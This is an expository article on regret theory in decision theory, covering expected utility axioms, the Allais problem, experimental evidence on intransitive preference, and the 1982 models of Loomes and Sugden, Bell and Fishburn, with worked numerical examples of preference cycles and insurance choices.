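# Regret theory and the transitivity of preference

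## Expected utility, transitivity and independence before 1982

Regret theory is a model of choice under uncertainty in which the value of an option depends partly on what the rejected option would have paid. On this view, someone who turns down a bet that then wins is worse off than someone who receives the same money without missing out on a win, and people take this into account when they choose. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, David Bell, and Peter Fishburn published the founding papers in 1982.

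Regret theory allows two patterns of choice that expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, rules out. First, a person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a preference cycle. Second, her choice between two options can depend on which of their payoffs occur together, even when each option's payoffs and their probabilities stay the same.

The statistician Leonard Savage (1951) proposed an older rule with a similar name, minimax regret. An option's maximum regret is the largest amount by which its payoff could fall short of the best payoff available in the same state of the world, and the rule is to choose the option whose maximum regret is smallest. Unlike regret theory, which weights each state by its probability, Savage's rule does not use probabilities.

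### State tables and lotteries

A decision problem, as Stefánsson sets it out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, consists of options, outcomes, and states of the world that determine which outcome each option leads to. A state table puts these together. Suppose a fair coin decides what three options pay:

| Option | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
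| B | 8 | 2 |
| B* | 2 | 8 |

An option's lottery (its marginal distribution) is the list of its payoffs and their probabilities, regardless of the states in which the payoffs occur. B and B* have the same lottery, an even chance of 8 or 2, so the pair A and B contains the same two lotteries as the pair A and B*.

However, the joint distributions differ. A joint distribution gives the probability of each pair of payoffs, one from each option. Someone who chooses A over B gets 10 instead of 8, or 0 instead of 2, a difference of 2 either way. Someone who chooses A over B* gets 10 instead of 2, or 0 instead of 8, a difference of 8 either way. If separate coins decided A and B, each of the four possible pairs would have probability 1/4, which gives a third joint distribution with the same lotteries. Preferences are correlation-sensitive if changing only the joint distribution can alter them.

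### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In expected utility theory a lottery L that pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ has the value

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where the utility u(x) is a number for how desirable the outcome x is. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that talk of such numbers is equivalent to a few conditions on preference. Write L ≽ M when a person finds L at least as good as M, L ≻ M when she strictly prefers L, and L ~ M when she is indifferent. Write pL + (1 − p)N for the mixture that yields lottery L with probability p and lottery N otherwise. The axioms are:

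- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then for some p strictly between 0 and 1, pL + (1 − p)N ~ M.
- Independence: for any N and any p above 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

For lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, so a + bu, with b positive, represents the same preferences as u, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. Ratios of utility differences are therefore meaningful and measurable. In Stefánsson's example, a person prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit. If she is indifferent between a banana for sure and a lottery that gives an apple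 with probability 0.75 and a citrus fruit otherwise, the banana's utility is three quarters of the way from the citrus fruit's to the apple's.

The independence axiom justifies adding the terms in the expected utility formula. If two lotteries both give outcome z with probability q, the term q·u(z) appears in both and cancels when the sums are compared, whatever z is.

Joint distributions have no place in this theory, because the axioms apply to lotteries and B and B* are one lottery. Stefánsson writes the assumption out as an axiom of its own, reduction of compound lotteries: a person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give every outcome the same probability. The algebra leads to the same place. State by state, the advantage of A over B is

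½[u(10) − u(8)] + ½[u(0) − u(2)],

and the advantage of A over B* is

½[u(10) − u(2)] + ½[u(0) − u(8)].

Both expressions contain the same four utilities with the same signs, so they are equal for every u. The regrouping works because each state contributes a plain difference between two utilities. If large differences were given disproportionate weight, the two sums could differ.

### The sure-thing principle and the Allais problem

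In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage started from state tables without given probabilities and derived both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences. His counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same payoffs in some set of states, the preference between them does not depend on what those payoffs are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) gives the principle in symbols. Let fAh be the option that pays what f pays in the states in A and what h pays in all other states. Then for any f, g, h and h′, fAh ≽ gAh if and only if fAh′ ≽ gAh′.

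The sure-thing principle applies only when the common payoff falls in the same states for both options, whereas independence applies to lotteries regardless of how their payoffs line up across states. Savage's axioms together imply independence because they also imply indifference between any two options with the same lottery. Without that indifference, a theory can satisfy the sure-thing principle and still violate independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that regret theory does this.

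The best-known evidence against independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 described two choices between lotteries, with payoffs in millions. In the first, P₁ pays 1 for certain, and P₂ pays 5 with probability 0.10, 1 with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. In the second, P₃ pays 1 with probability 0.11 and otherwise nothing, and P₄ pays 5 with probability 0.10 and otherwise nothing. Allais expected many people to choose P₁ and P₄. One way to lay the lotteries out is by the draw of one ticket out of a hundred:

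| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P₂ | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| P₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P₄ | 0 | 5 | 0 |

On tickets 1 to 11, P₃ pays the same as P₁, and P₄ the same as P₂. On the other 89 tickets, both options pay 1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Anyone who obeys the sure-thing principle ignores those 89 tickets and so, indifference aside, chooses either P₁ and P₃ or P₂ and P₄.

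The usual answers break independence even without the tickets. Let Q be the lottery that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. P₁ combines a 0.11 chance of a sure million with a 0.89 chance of a million, and P₂ replaces the sure million with Q. P₃ and P₄ are the same as P₁ and P₂, respectively, except that the 0.89 chance is of nothing. By independence, both choices reduce to a sure million against Q. Preferring P₁ to P₂ means that 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and preferring P₄ to P₃ means the reverse inequality, so no utility function u allows both preferences.

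Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found the Allais pattern in 17 of 29 subjects in 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Savage had shown the same pattern when Allais put the problem to him in Paris in 1952. On reflection he decided that this was a mistake, comparable to a logical inconsistency in his beliefs, and changed his preference rather than his axiom. Allais, however, saw no rational requirement to obey independence. He thought that consistency required a person to rank lotteries in a complete and transitive order, and to respect stochastic dominance (to find a lottery at least as good as another if, for every payoff level, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level). The most prominent critic of expected utility therefore accepted transitivity, and many of the models that others later built to fit his problem also assume it.

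### Transitivity and the early evidence against it

Part of the reason for this reluctance is mathematical. If each option has a utility and people choose the option with the higher one, a cycle would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which no numbers satisfy. A theorist who gives up independence loses the simple expected utility formula, but one who gives up transitivity can no longer assume that each option has a value of its own.

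The other part is an argument about exploitation, which Stefánsson traces to Davidson and colleagues in 1955. Suppose someone prefers y to x, z to y and x to z, and starts with x. She should be willing to pay a little for each swap from x to y, from y to z, and from z back to x. She then has x again but less money, and the cycle can repeat. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) report that most theorists conclude that violating transitivity would not be rational, though they name Fishburn among the dissenters.

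May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people's actual preferences are not even approximately transitive in many economic situations. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes how May, a mathematician, asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. From best to worst, the partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in looks; and z, x, y in wealth. Each partner therefore beat one rival on two of the three criteria and lost to the other on two. Seventeen students (27 percent) chose x over y, y over z and z over x. May interpreted this as the paradox of majority voting, with one person's criteria in place of the voters.

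The choices were hypothetical, and students could not declare two partners equal, so some of the cycles may have come from students choosing arbitrarily between partners they liked equally. The sociologist Arnold Rose made a similar point in 1957. As Moscati recounts, Rose had 74 students judge which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the exercise two months later. He counted 341 circular patterns the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90 percent of the first set did not recur. A cycle is evidence of intransitive preference only if the same person produces it repeatedly. Rose attributed the patterns that did not recur to carelessness, and the rest to crimes that the students had ranked almost equally.

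The psychologist Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed his experiment to find such people. He used five gambles, each with one prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card stated a gamble's prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky guessed that some people would overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but would notice the large difference between a and e and choose the better chance. He called this decision rule a lexicographic semiorder.

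Eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates showed signs of this pattern in a preliminary session, and Tversky invited them back once a week for five weeks. They chose between every pair of gambles 20 times in all, and played one of their chosen gambles for money at the end of each session. Since people waver, Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By that measure, six of the eight violated transitivity, five of them significantly at the 0.05 level. One student chose a over b in 75 percent of trials, b over c in 85 percent, c over d in 80 percent and d over e in 85 percent, but a over e in only 15 percent. Afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

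Tversky selected these eight people for their tendency to cycle, so their choices cannot show how common cycles are. He said he wanted to know whether reliable cycles could occur at all, and under what conditions. In a new group of 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with these gambles, but only 6 did when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning. A second experiment, on choosing college applicants, also began with 36 students, and 15 passed the screening. In their choices, 30.7 percent of triples were intransitive, while the best-fitting transitive model implied 19.9 percent.

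Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, objected to Tversky's statistics. They gave his gambles to hundreds of people and found very few who repeated an intransitive pattern. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies and finds no unambiguous evidence of intransitivity.

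Tversky's paper also contains a theorem that does not depend on his data. Suppose a person compares two options x and y dimension by dimension, passes each difference in subjective value through an increasing function φᵢ, with φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ), and adds up the results:

x ≽ y if and only if φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) ≥ 0.

This is the additive difference model. A person who chooses this way need not ignore any information, unlike someone who follows a lexicographic semiorder. Tversky proved that with three or more dimensions her preferences are transitive if and only if every φᵢ is linear, so that φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ for some positive tᵢ. His dimensions were attributes such as intelligence and experience, but they can also be states of the world, with payoffs as the values and probabilities as weights. Birnbaum and Schmidt class regret theory as a model of this kind. With three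 or more states, the model either compares payoffs by the difference in their utilities, which gives expected utility, or allows a preference cycle.

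## 1982: choice that depends on the outcome forgone

Loomes and Sugden worked out regret theory at the University of Newcastle in 1981. Sugden (2015) recalls in *The history of 'Regret Theory'* that Loomes asked him during a tea break why theorists treated transitivity as an axiom of rationality. Sugden answered that there was no real justification, since Savage's minimax regret was a consistent way of reasoning and could produce cyclical preferences. A colleague later told Loomes about a radio programme on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which led him to their paper *Prospect Theory* (1979). It reports many experimental choices that violate expected utility and offers a new theory to explain them. Loomes sketched a regret-based explanation for many of the same choices, and he and Sugden began writing it up in April 1981. *Econometrica* rejected the paper, but the *Economic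 Journal* published it in December 1982 as *Regret Theory: An Alternative Theory of Rational Choice Under Uncertainty*.

They learned only late in the writing that two others had reached very similar theories. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, wanted to explain the known violations of expected utility and make the theory a better guide to making decisions. He argued that expected utility seems to fail because money alone does not fully describe an outcome. Fishburn (1982), in *Nontransitive measurable utility*, started from the theory's axioms. Many people systematically violate them, as he noted in *SSB utility theory and decision-making under uncertainty*, so he looked for weaker axioms that would still allow a numerical measure of preference. The decision theorist Peter Wakker traces the mathematics back to Kreweras in 1961.

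### Loomes and Sugden's model

The model begins with choiceless utility, c(x). This is the utility a person would get from x if it simply came to her, through luck or a government's decision, without her having chosen it. When she has chosen, she also compares x with the payoff y that the other option would have given her in the same state. Her modified utility is

m(x, y) = c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y)).

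The function R turns the difference between the two choiceless utilities into a gain or loss of satisfaction. R(0) is 0 and R never falls as the difference rises, so R is negative or zero if x is worse than y and positive or zero if x is better. Loomes and Sugden call the loss regret and the gain rejoicing.

Suppose that options A and B pay xᵢ and yᵢ in state i, which has probability pᵢ. If she takes A, she can expect p₁m(x₁, y₁) + … + pₙm(xₙ, yₙ). If she takes B, the roles of x and y are reversed. She therefore finds A at least as good as B if and only if

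p₁[m(x₁, y₁) − m(y₁, x₁)] + … + pₙ[m(xₙ, yₙ) − m(yₙ, xₙ)] ≥ 0.

Each bracket depends only on the difference d = c(x) − c(y), because

m(x, y) − m(y, x) = c(x) − c(y) + R(d) − R(−d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

Loomes and Sugden call the right-hand side Q(d). (It has nothing to do with the lottery Q in the Allais problem above.) The regret function is then ψ(x, y) = Q(c(x) − c(y)), and the choice rule becomes

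A ≽ B if and only if p₁ψ(x₁, y₁) + … + pₙψ(xₙ, yₙ) ≥ 0.

The sum on the left is the regret value of A against B. Since Q(−d) = −Q(d), the regret value of B against A is the same number with the opposite sign. Q is also increasing, so a larger advantage always counts for more.

If Q is linear, so that Q(d) = kd with k positive, the regret value is k times the difference between the two options' expected choiceless utilities. Choices then follow expected utility theory, with c as the utility function. A person can therefore feel a great deal of regret and still choose exactly as an expected utility maximiser would. Suppose she feels no rejoicing, and her regret is proportional to the shortfall, so that R(−d) = −rd for positive d. Then Q(d) = (1 + r)d, which is linear however large r is. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, get the same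 result with a version of the model in which people minimise average regret.

To depart from expected utility, regret has to grow faster than the shortfall. Suppose that there is still no rejoicing but R(−d) = −d². For positive d this gives

Q(d) = d + d²,

which is convex. A difference of 4 now counts for 20, while differences of 3 and 1 count for 12 and 2. One large difference outweighs the two smaller ones that compose it, which is the definition of regret aversion: ψ(h, l) > ψ(h, m) + ψ(m, l) whenever h is above m and m above l.

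Every strictly convex Q has this property. Because Q starts from zero and curves upwards, for any positive differences a and b, Q(a) is less than a/(a + b) times Q(a + b), and Q(b) is less than b/(a + b) times Q(a + b). Adding the two inequalities gives Q(a) + Q(b) < Q(a + b). The converse does not hold, and Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan give an example of a function that satisfies the inequality but is concave for large differences. Regret aversion is therefore a slightly weaker assumption than convexity.

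A convex Q does not change every choice. A, B and B* in the coin table above have two equally likely states, so the regret value is half the Q of one difference minus half the Q of the other. Its sign depends only on which difference is larger, and expected utility gives the same sign. Pairing A with B* instead of B can therefore change how strongly a person prefers one option, but not which one she prefers. The preferred option can change only if the states have unequal probabilities or there are more than two of them.

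### Bell's two attributes

Bell had published the core of his model a year earlier. In *Explaining Utility Theory Paradoxes by Decision Regret* (1981), Bell made the utility of an outcome depend on two attributes. One is how strongly the person prefers the wealth she ends up with. The other is "decision regret", or happiness, when she looks back on the decision. Braun and Muermann (2003), in *The Impact of Regret on the Demand for Insurance*, write the form that Bell shared with Loomes and Sugden as

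u(x, y) = v(x) + g(v(x) − v(y)).

Replacing v with c and g with R turns this expression into m(x, y). The two differ in interpretation. Bell kept the expected utility formula but included regret in the description of each outcome, so a decision maker can trade money against regret much as she might trade salary against commuting time.

The second attribute suggests that people would pay to avoid regret, and one way to avoid it is not to learn how the rejected option turned out. In *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (1983), Bell called the amount a person would pay not to learn the forgone lottery's result a regret premium. Braun and Muermann describe a related experiment, which the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg summarised in 1999. Subjects chose between a risky and a safe gamble and always learned the result of the one they chose. Some also learned the risky gamble's result whatever they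 chose, and others the safe gamble's. In each group, subjects most often chose the gamble whose result they would see anyway, and so did not learn the result of the other.

That is good evidence that people anticipate regret, but it also shows a simplification in the choice rule, which uses the same ψ whether or not the person will learn what the other option would have paid. Someone who takes a sure million, for example, may never hear how the alternative turned out.

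Regret also differs from disappointment. Braun and Muermann, following Zeelenberg and colleagues, say that a person feels regret when another choice would have turned out better, and disappointment when the same choice would have turned out better in another state of the world. Only the comparison between choices enters ψ. An uninsured man whose house burns down regrets not buying insurance and is disappointed that there was a fire.

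### Fishburn's SSB utility

Fishburn's objects of choice are lotteries, and his representation assigns a number ψ(L, M) to every pair of them, with L ≻ M exactly when ψ(L, M) is positive. In the terms that *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* uses for his theorem, this function is skew-symmetric, meaning that ψ(L, M) = −ψ(M, L), and bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two lotteries separately. Hence the name skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. If L pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ and M pays yⱼ with probability qⱼ, bilinearity gives

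ψ(L, M) = the sum over all i and j of pᵢqⱼψ(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Fishburn's formula pairs every payoff xᵢ of L with every payoff yⱼ of M and weights each pair by the product of their probabilities, pᵢqⱼ. When the lotteries are independent, pᵢqⱼ is also the probability that xᵢ and yⱼ occur together, so treating each pair as a state of the world and applying Loomes and Sugden's rule gives the same formula. For independent lotteries, regret theory is therefore SSB utility with ψ(x, y) = Q(c(x) − c(y)). Fishburn's ψ is more general because it need not depend on a difference in utilities.

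When the lotteries are not independent, the models can disagree. Fishburn's 1982 model applies to lotteries, so it cannot distinguish B from B*. It allows preference cycles but not correlation sensitivity. He and others soon adapted it to state tables. Fishburn and LaValle's *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1987) considers options that give a lottery in each state, applies the SSB formula within each state and averages the results over the states. Fishburn's *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) derives Loomes and Sugden's state-by-state rule, with a general ψ, from a weakened set of Savage's axioms.

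*SSB utility theory* (1984) explains that SSB utility drops transitivity and independence but keeps continuity and a convexity condition. The convexity condition is a weaker form of independence. If a person prefers L to both M and N, she also prefers L to any mixture of M and N, because ψ(L, αM + (1 − α)N) is a weighted average of two positive numbers.

What she need not do is keep her preference when both sides change. Mix L and M with the same lottery N, giving N the share 1 − α. Multiplying out the bilinear formula, and using ψ(N, N) = 0, gives

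ψ(αL + (1 − α)N, αM + (1 − α)N) = α{αψ(L, M) + (1 − α)[ψ(L, N) + ψ(N, M)]}.

In expected utility theory, ψ(L, N) + ψ(N, M) is the utility of L minus that of N, plus the utility of N minus that of M. N cancels, so the sum equals ψ(L, M) and the preference between the mixtures is the same as between L and M. In general, N does not cancel. If the sum has the opposite sign to ψ(L, M), a small enough α reverses the preference.

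### The Allais choices

In Allais's first choice, between the sure million (P₁) and the gamble P₂, it makes no difference whether one draw or two decide the payoffs, since P₁ always pays the same. The regret value of P₂ against P₁, with payoffs in millions, is

V₁ = 0.10ψ(5, 1) + 0.89ψ(1, 1) + 0.01ψ(0, 1) = 0.10ψ(5, 1) − 0.01ψ(1, 0).

In the second choice, between P₃ and P₄, the number of draws does matter:

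| P₄ pays | P₃ pays | Probability, separate draws | Probability, one ticket for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.011 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.099 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.801 | 0.89 |

With separate draws, the regret value of P₄ against P₃ is

V₂ = 0.011ψ(5, 1) + 0.089ψ(5, 0) − 0.099ψ(1, 0).

Subtracting V₁ leaves −0.089ψ(5, 1), 0.089ψ(5, 0) and −0.089ψ(1, 0), so

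V₂ = V₁ + 0.089[ψ(5, 0) − ψ(5, 1) − ψ(1, 0)].

The bracket is zero in expected utility theory and positive for anyone regret averse. The number 0.089 is the probability that P₄ pays 5 million while P₃ pays nothing, a painful combination for someone who chose P₃. This combination cannot occur in the first choice, where the safe option always pays a million.

Suppose that c(0) = 0, c(1) = 10 and c(5) = 12, and that Q(d) = d + d² as before. Then ψ(5, 1) = 6, ψ(1, 0) = 110 and ψ(5, 0) = 156. V₁ is 0.6 − 1.1 = −0.5, so the person takes the sure million. V₂ is −0.5 + 0.089 × 40 = 3.06, so she takes P₄. These are the usual answers. With the same c but a linear Q, she would have taken P₂ in the first choice, so regret aversion affects both answers.

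Regret aversion over these payoffs and a preference for P₁ do not together guarantee the pattern, because the extra term must also be large enough to outweigh V₁. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, who derive the same equation, incorrectly state that the two conditions are sufficient. If c(5) is 10.1 instead of 12, V₁ is about −1.09 and the extra term is only about 0.18. A person with these values is regret averse and prefers P₁, but she also prefers P₃, in line with expected utility.

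Their numerical example produces the Allais pattern only under some conditions. It uses a convex Q and a logarithmic utility function that assumes the person already has some money. For one value of the regret parameter, the person makes the Allais choices if their initial money is below about $21,000, and chooses P₂ and P₄ if it is higher. When Q is almost linear, the threshold drops to about ten cents. Reducing the prizes has the same effect as increasing the initial money, which fits reports that the pattern may not appear with small prizes. Because this Q keeps preferences over independent lotteries transitive, the example also shows that regret theory can violate independence without violating transitivity.

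If a single ticket decides both payoffs, the last column of the table applies. There is no longer a 0.089 chance of 5 against nothing, and V₂ = 0.10ψ(5, 1) − 0.01ψ(1, 0), which equals V₁. The person in the first example now prefers P₃ to P₄. Neither lottery has changed, only their joint distribution, so her preferences are correlation-sensitive. The two values are equal because any state with probability p in which both options pay the same amount z contributes pψ(z, z) = 0 to the regret value. The sure-thing principle therefore holds, even though independence fails.

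This casts doubt on a common way of arguing for expected utility, which is to lay the Allais lotteries out in a table of a hundred tickets so that the common payoffs are visible. In regret theory, the table creates a new decision problem for a person who had first imagined separate draws, so she has a reason to change her answer without having made a mistake. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan note that more people follow expected utility when they see the lotteries in this form, and conclude that these people did not use regret theory. Their conclusion assumes that the columns of the table stand for separate draws. If subjects read the table as one draw, regret theory predicts the change.

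### Prospect theory and the same evidence

Kahneman and Tversky explained such choices by the way people treat probabilities. In the 1979 version of prospect theory, a lottery that pays x₁ with probability p₁ and x₂ with probability p₂ has the value

w(p₁)U(x₁) + w(p₂)U(x₂),

where U measures gains and losses from a reference point and w is a weighting function. People give small probabilities too much weight, and they treat a certain payoff as much better than a very likely one. Loomes and Sugden left the probabilities as they are and transformed the differences between payoffs.

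One of Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problems shows how differently the two theories work. Most of their subjects preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When the chances of winning were a quarter as large, 25 percent for 3,000 and 20 percent for 4,000, most preferred the chance of 4,000. In *Choice Under Uncertainty*, Machina (1990) calls this the common ratio effect and reports that experiments have systematically found it. This pattern violates independence because the second pair mixes each option in the first with a 75 percent chance of nothing.

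In prospect theory, the drop from certainty to 80 percent costs a lottery more weight, proportionally, than the drop from 25 to 20 percent. In regret theory, suppose that c measures money in thousands and Q(d) = d + d². The regret value of the riskier option in the first choice is

0.80Q(1) − 0.20Q(3) = 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8.

In the second choice, with separate draws, both options win with probability 0.05, only the riskier one wins with probability 0.15, and only the safer one wins with probability 0.20. The regret value is

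0.05Q(1) + 0.15Q(4) − 0.20Q(3) = 0.1 + 3 − 2.4 = 0.7.

The sign changes even though the probabilities are not reweighted and c is linear. Expected utility with this c would favour the riskier option in both choices.

Kahneman and Tversky also ran the second choice as a game in two stages. With probability 0.75 the game ended and the player got nothing. Otherwise she received either 3,000 or an 80 percent chance of 4,000, whichever she had picked before the game began. The overall chances of winning are again 25 and 20 percent, but 78 percent of the subjects picked the 3,000. Kahneman and Tversky explained this by saying that people ignore the stage that the two options share. Loomes and Sugden could explain it without this assumption. When the game ends early, both options pay nothing in the same state, so the regret value is a quarter of −0.8, or −0.2, and the safer option is preferred.

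Both theories can therefore explain these choices, so the choices alone cannot distinguish between them. A sharper comparison changes only the joint distribution of the lotteries' payoffs. Apart from the preliminary steps in which people simplify a problem, prospect theory values each lottery separately, so this change should not affect its predictions. If people choose differently when the same final payoffs are described as gains rather than losses, prospect theory can explain this by a shift in the reference point, whereas regret theory needs an additional assumption.

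### Gambling and insurance

Many people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. This is awkward for expected utility theory, because someone with a concave utility function should refuse even a fair bet. Machina describes Milton Friedman and Savage's 1948 explanation, a utility function that is concave at low levels of wealth and convex at high ones.

Regret theory can explain the combination with a choiceless utility function that is a straight line. Suppose that a ticket costs 1 and wins 1,000 with probability 0.001, and that insurance costs 1 and covers a loss of 1,000 that has the same probability. Both prices are fair. The table shows the change in wealth:

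| Option | Probability 0.001 | Probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | +999 | −1 |
| Do not buy it | 0 | 0 |
| Insure | −1 | −1 |
| Do not insure | −1,000 | 0 |

Buying is better by 999 in the rare state and worse by 1 in the common one, for the ticket and for the insurance alike. Both purchases therefore have the regret value

0.001Q(999) − 0.999Q(1).

This is zero if Q is linear. If Q is strictly convex, Q(999) is more than 999 times Q(1), so the person buys both the lottery ticket and the insurance. Lotteries and insurers must charge more than the fair price to make a profit, and she would pay somewhat more. If c is concave instead of linear, insurance becomes more attractive and the ticket less so, and she may stop gambling.

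The same reasoning applies to any fair bet or fair insurance when the event has a probability below one half. Above one half, her preferences reverse. She turns down a fair bet that she would probably win, and stays uninsured against a loss that will probably happen. Kahneman and Tversky had found a similar reversal. Most of their subjects took the sure 3,000 in the problem above, but preferred an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. With the numbers above, the regret value of the gamble is −0.8 for gains and 0.8 for losses.

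These results depend on there being only two options. A real insurance customer can usually choose how much cover to buy. Braun and Muermann assume that she compares her final wealth with the most she could have had in the same state if she had known the loss in advance:

u(w) = v(w) − k·g(v(wₘₐₓ) − v(w)).

Here g is convex and k measures how much she cares about regret. She would regret buying full cover if nothing happened and buying none if she suffered a large loss, so she chooses an amount in between. She buys less than the amount that maximizes expected utility when that amount is large, as it is at fair prices, and more when it is small. In the two-option example, regret aversion made full insurance at a fair price more attractive than none, but when partial cover is available, it leads her to buy less than full insurance.

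### The claim that such choices are rational

Kahneman and Tversky offered prospect theory as a description of behaviour, and thought that people would normally correct their inconsistent preferences if they noticed them. Loomes and Sugden made the stronger claim that choices influenced by regret can be rational. They argued that people feel regret and rejoicing and can foresee these feelings when they choose. In their view, someone who takes these feelings into account and maximises expected satisfaction acts as sensibly as someone who has no such feelings and maximises expected utility. They did not claim that this was the only rational way to choose.

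The forgone payoff does not change what a person can buy with the money she received, so one might object that her regret is irrational. Loomes and Sugden answered that rationality is a standard for choices, not experiences. Economists usually treat tastes this way. They do not call a person irrational for disliking coffee, and they expect her to consider the dislike when she orders. The reply is weaker against someone who accepts that people feel regret but thinks they should try to overcome it, especially if avoiding it costs them money.

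Bell wrote more cautiously that including regret "may" make expected utility theory a more convincing guide to decisions. Wakker admires regret theory as a description, but said in 2015 that, unlike Loomes and Sugden, he considers such behaviour irrational.

Evidence about what people think after reflection does little to support either side. Some defenders of expected utility expected most people to correct their Allais choices, as Savage had corrected his. Machina cites three studies, from 1968 and 1974, in which subjects answered problems of this type and then read arguments for and against expected utility. None found a predominant net movement towards the expected utility answers. The subjects may have had good reasons for keeping their choices, or they may not have been persuaded by a sound argument. Either way, Loomes and Sugden's defence applies to one choice at a time, and a person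 whose choices are each defensible in this way can still have cyclic preferences.

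## Cycles, dominance and the money pump, 1983 to 1994

Three options are enough to show how choices that are each defensible under regret theory can together form a cycle. The options below come from a later experiment by Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden. *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2021) uses them as its opening example. D has the largest prize, P has a better chance of a smaller one, and S pays a fixed amount for certain.

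| Option | State 1 (probability 0.3) | State 2 (probability 0.3) | State 3 (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Take a person whose choiceless utilities are c(0) = 0, c(4) = 1, c(8) = 1.7 and c(18) = 3. As in the earlier examples, she feels regret but no rejoicing, and Q(d) = d + d² for positive d. The regret function then has these values:

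- ψ(18, 8) = Q(1.3) = 2.99
- ψ(18, 4) = Q(2) = 6
- ψ(8, 4) = Q(0.7) = 1.19
- ψ(8, 0) = Q(1.7) = 4.59
- ψ(4, 0) = Q(1) = 2

Weighting each state by its probability gives the regret values:

- P against D: 0.3 × (−2.99) + 0.3 × 4.59 = 0.48
- S against P: 0.6 × (−1.19) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.086
- D against S: 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.4

All three are positive, so she prefers P to D, S to P, and D to S. A different state determines each preference. She prefers P to D because of state 2, where P pays 8 and D pays nothing. She prefers S to P because of state 3, and D to S because of state 1, where D pays 18 and S pays 4.

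If Q is linear, so that Q(d) = d, the same three comparisons give 0.12, −0.02 and −0.1. These are differences between the options' expected choiceless utilities (0.90 for D, 1.02 for P and 1.00 for S), so they must add up to zero and cannot all be positive. She ranks P first, S second and D last.

The cancellation also happens within each state. In state 1, moving from D to P loses 1.3 units of choiceless utility, moving from P to S loses 0.7, and moving from S back to D gains 2. With the convex Q, the gain counts for 6 and the two losses together count for only 4.18, which leaves a surplus of 1.82. State 2 also leaves a surplus, of 1.4. State 3 leaves none, because its only gain and only loss are equal. Weighted by probability, the surpluses total 0.966, which is the sum of the three regret values. A person who compares options state by state can therefore find an advantage in every step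 around a loop that ends where it began.

The surplus also determines the direction of the cycle. In the opposite direction, the regret values add up to −0.966, so no regret-averse person can prefer D to P, P to S and S to D. Regret aversion does not guarantee a cycle among these options, however. If Q(d) = d + kd² and the choiceless utilities stay the same, the cycle appears only when k is above 0.2. With k = 0.1, the person ranks P above S and S above D, as she would under expected utility.

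### The general form of 1987

The 1982 model derives ψ from two other functions, c and Q. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden (1987) dropped c and worked with ψ directly. They kept the choice rule and still required ψ to be skew-symmetric, to rise with the payoff received and to fall with the payoff forgone. Regret aversion is a further assumption about the shape of ψ.

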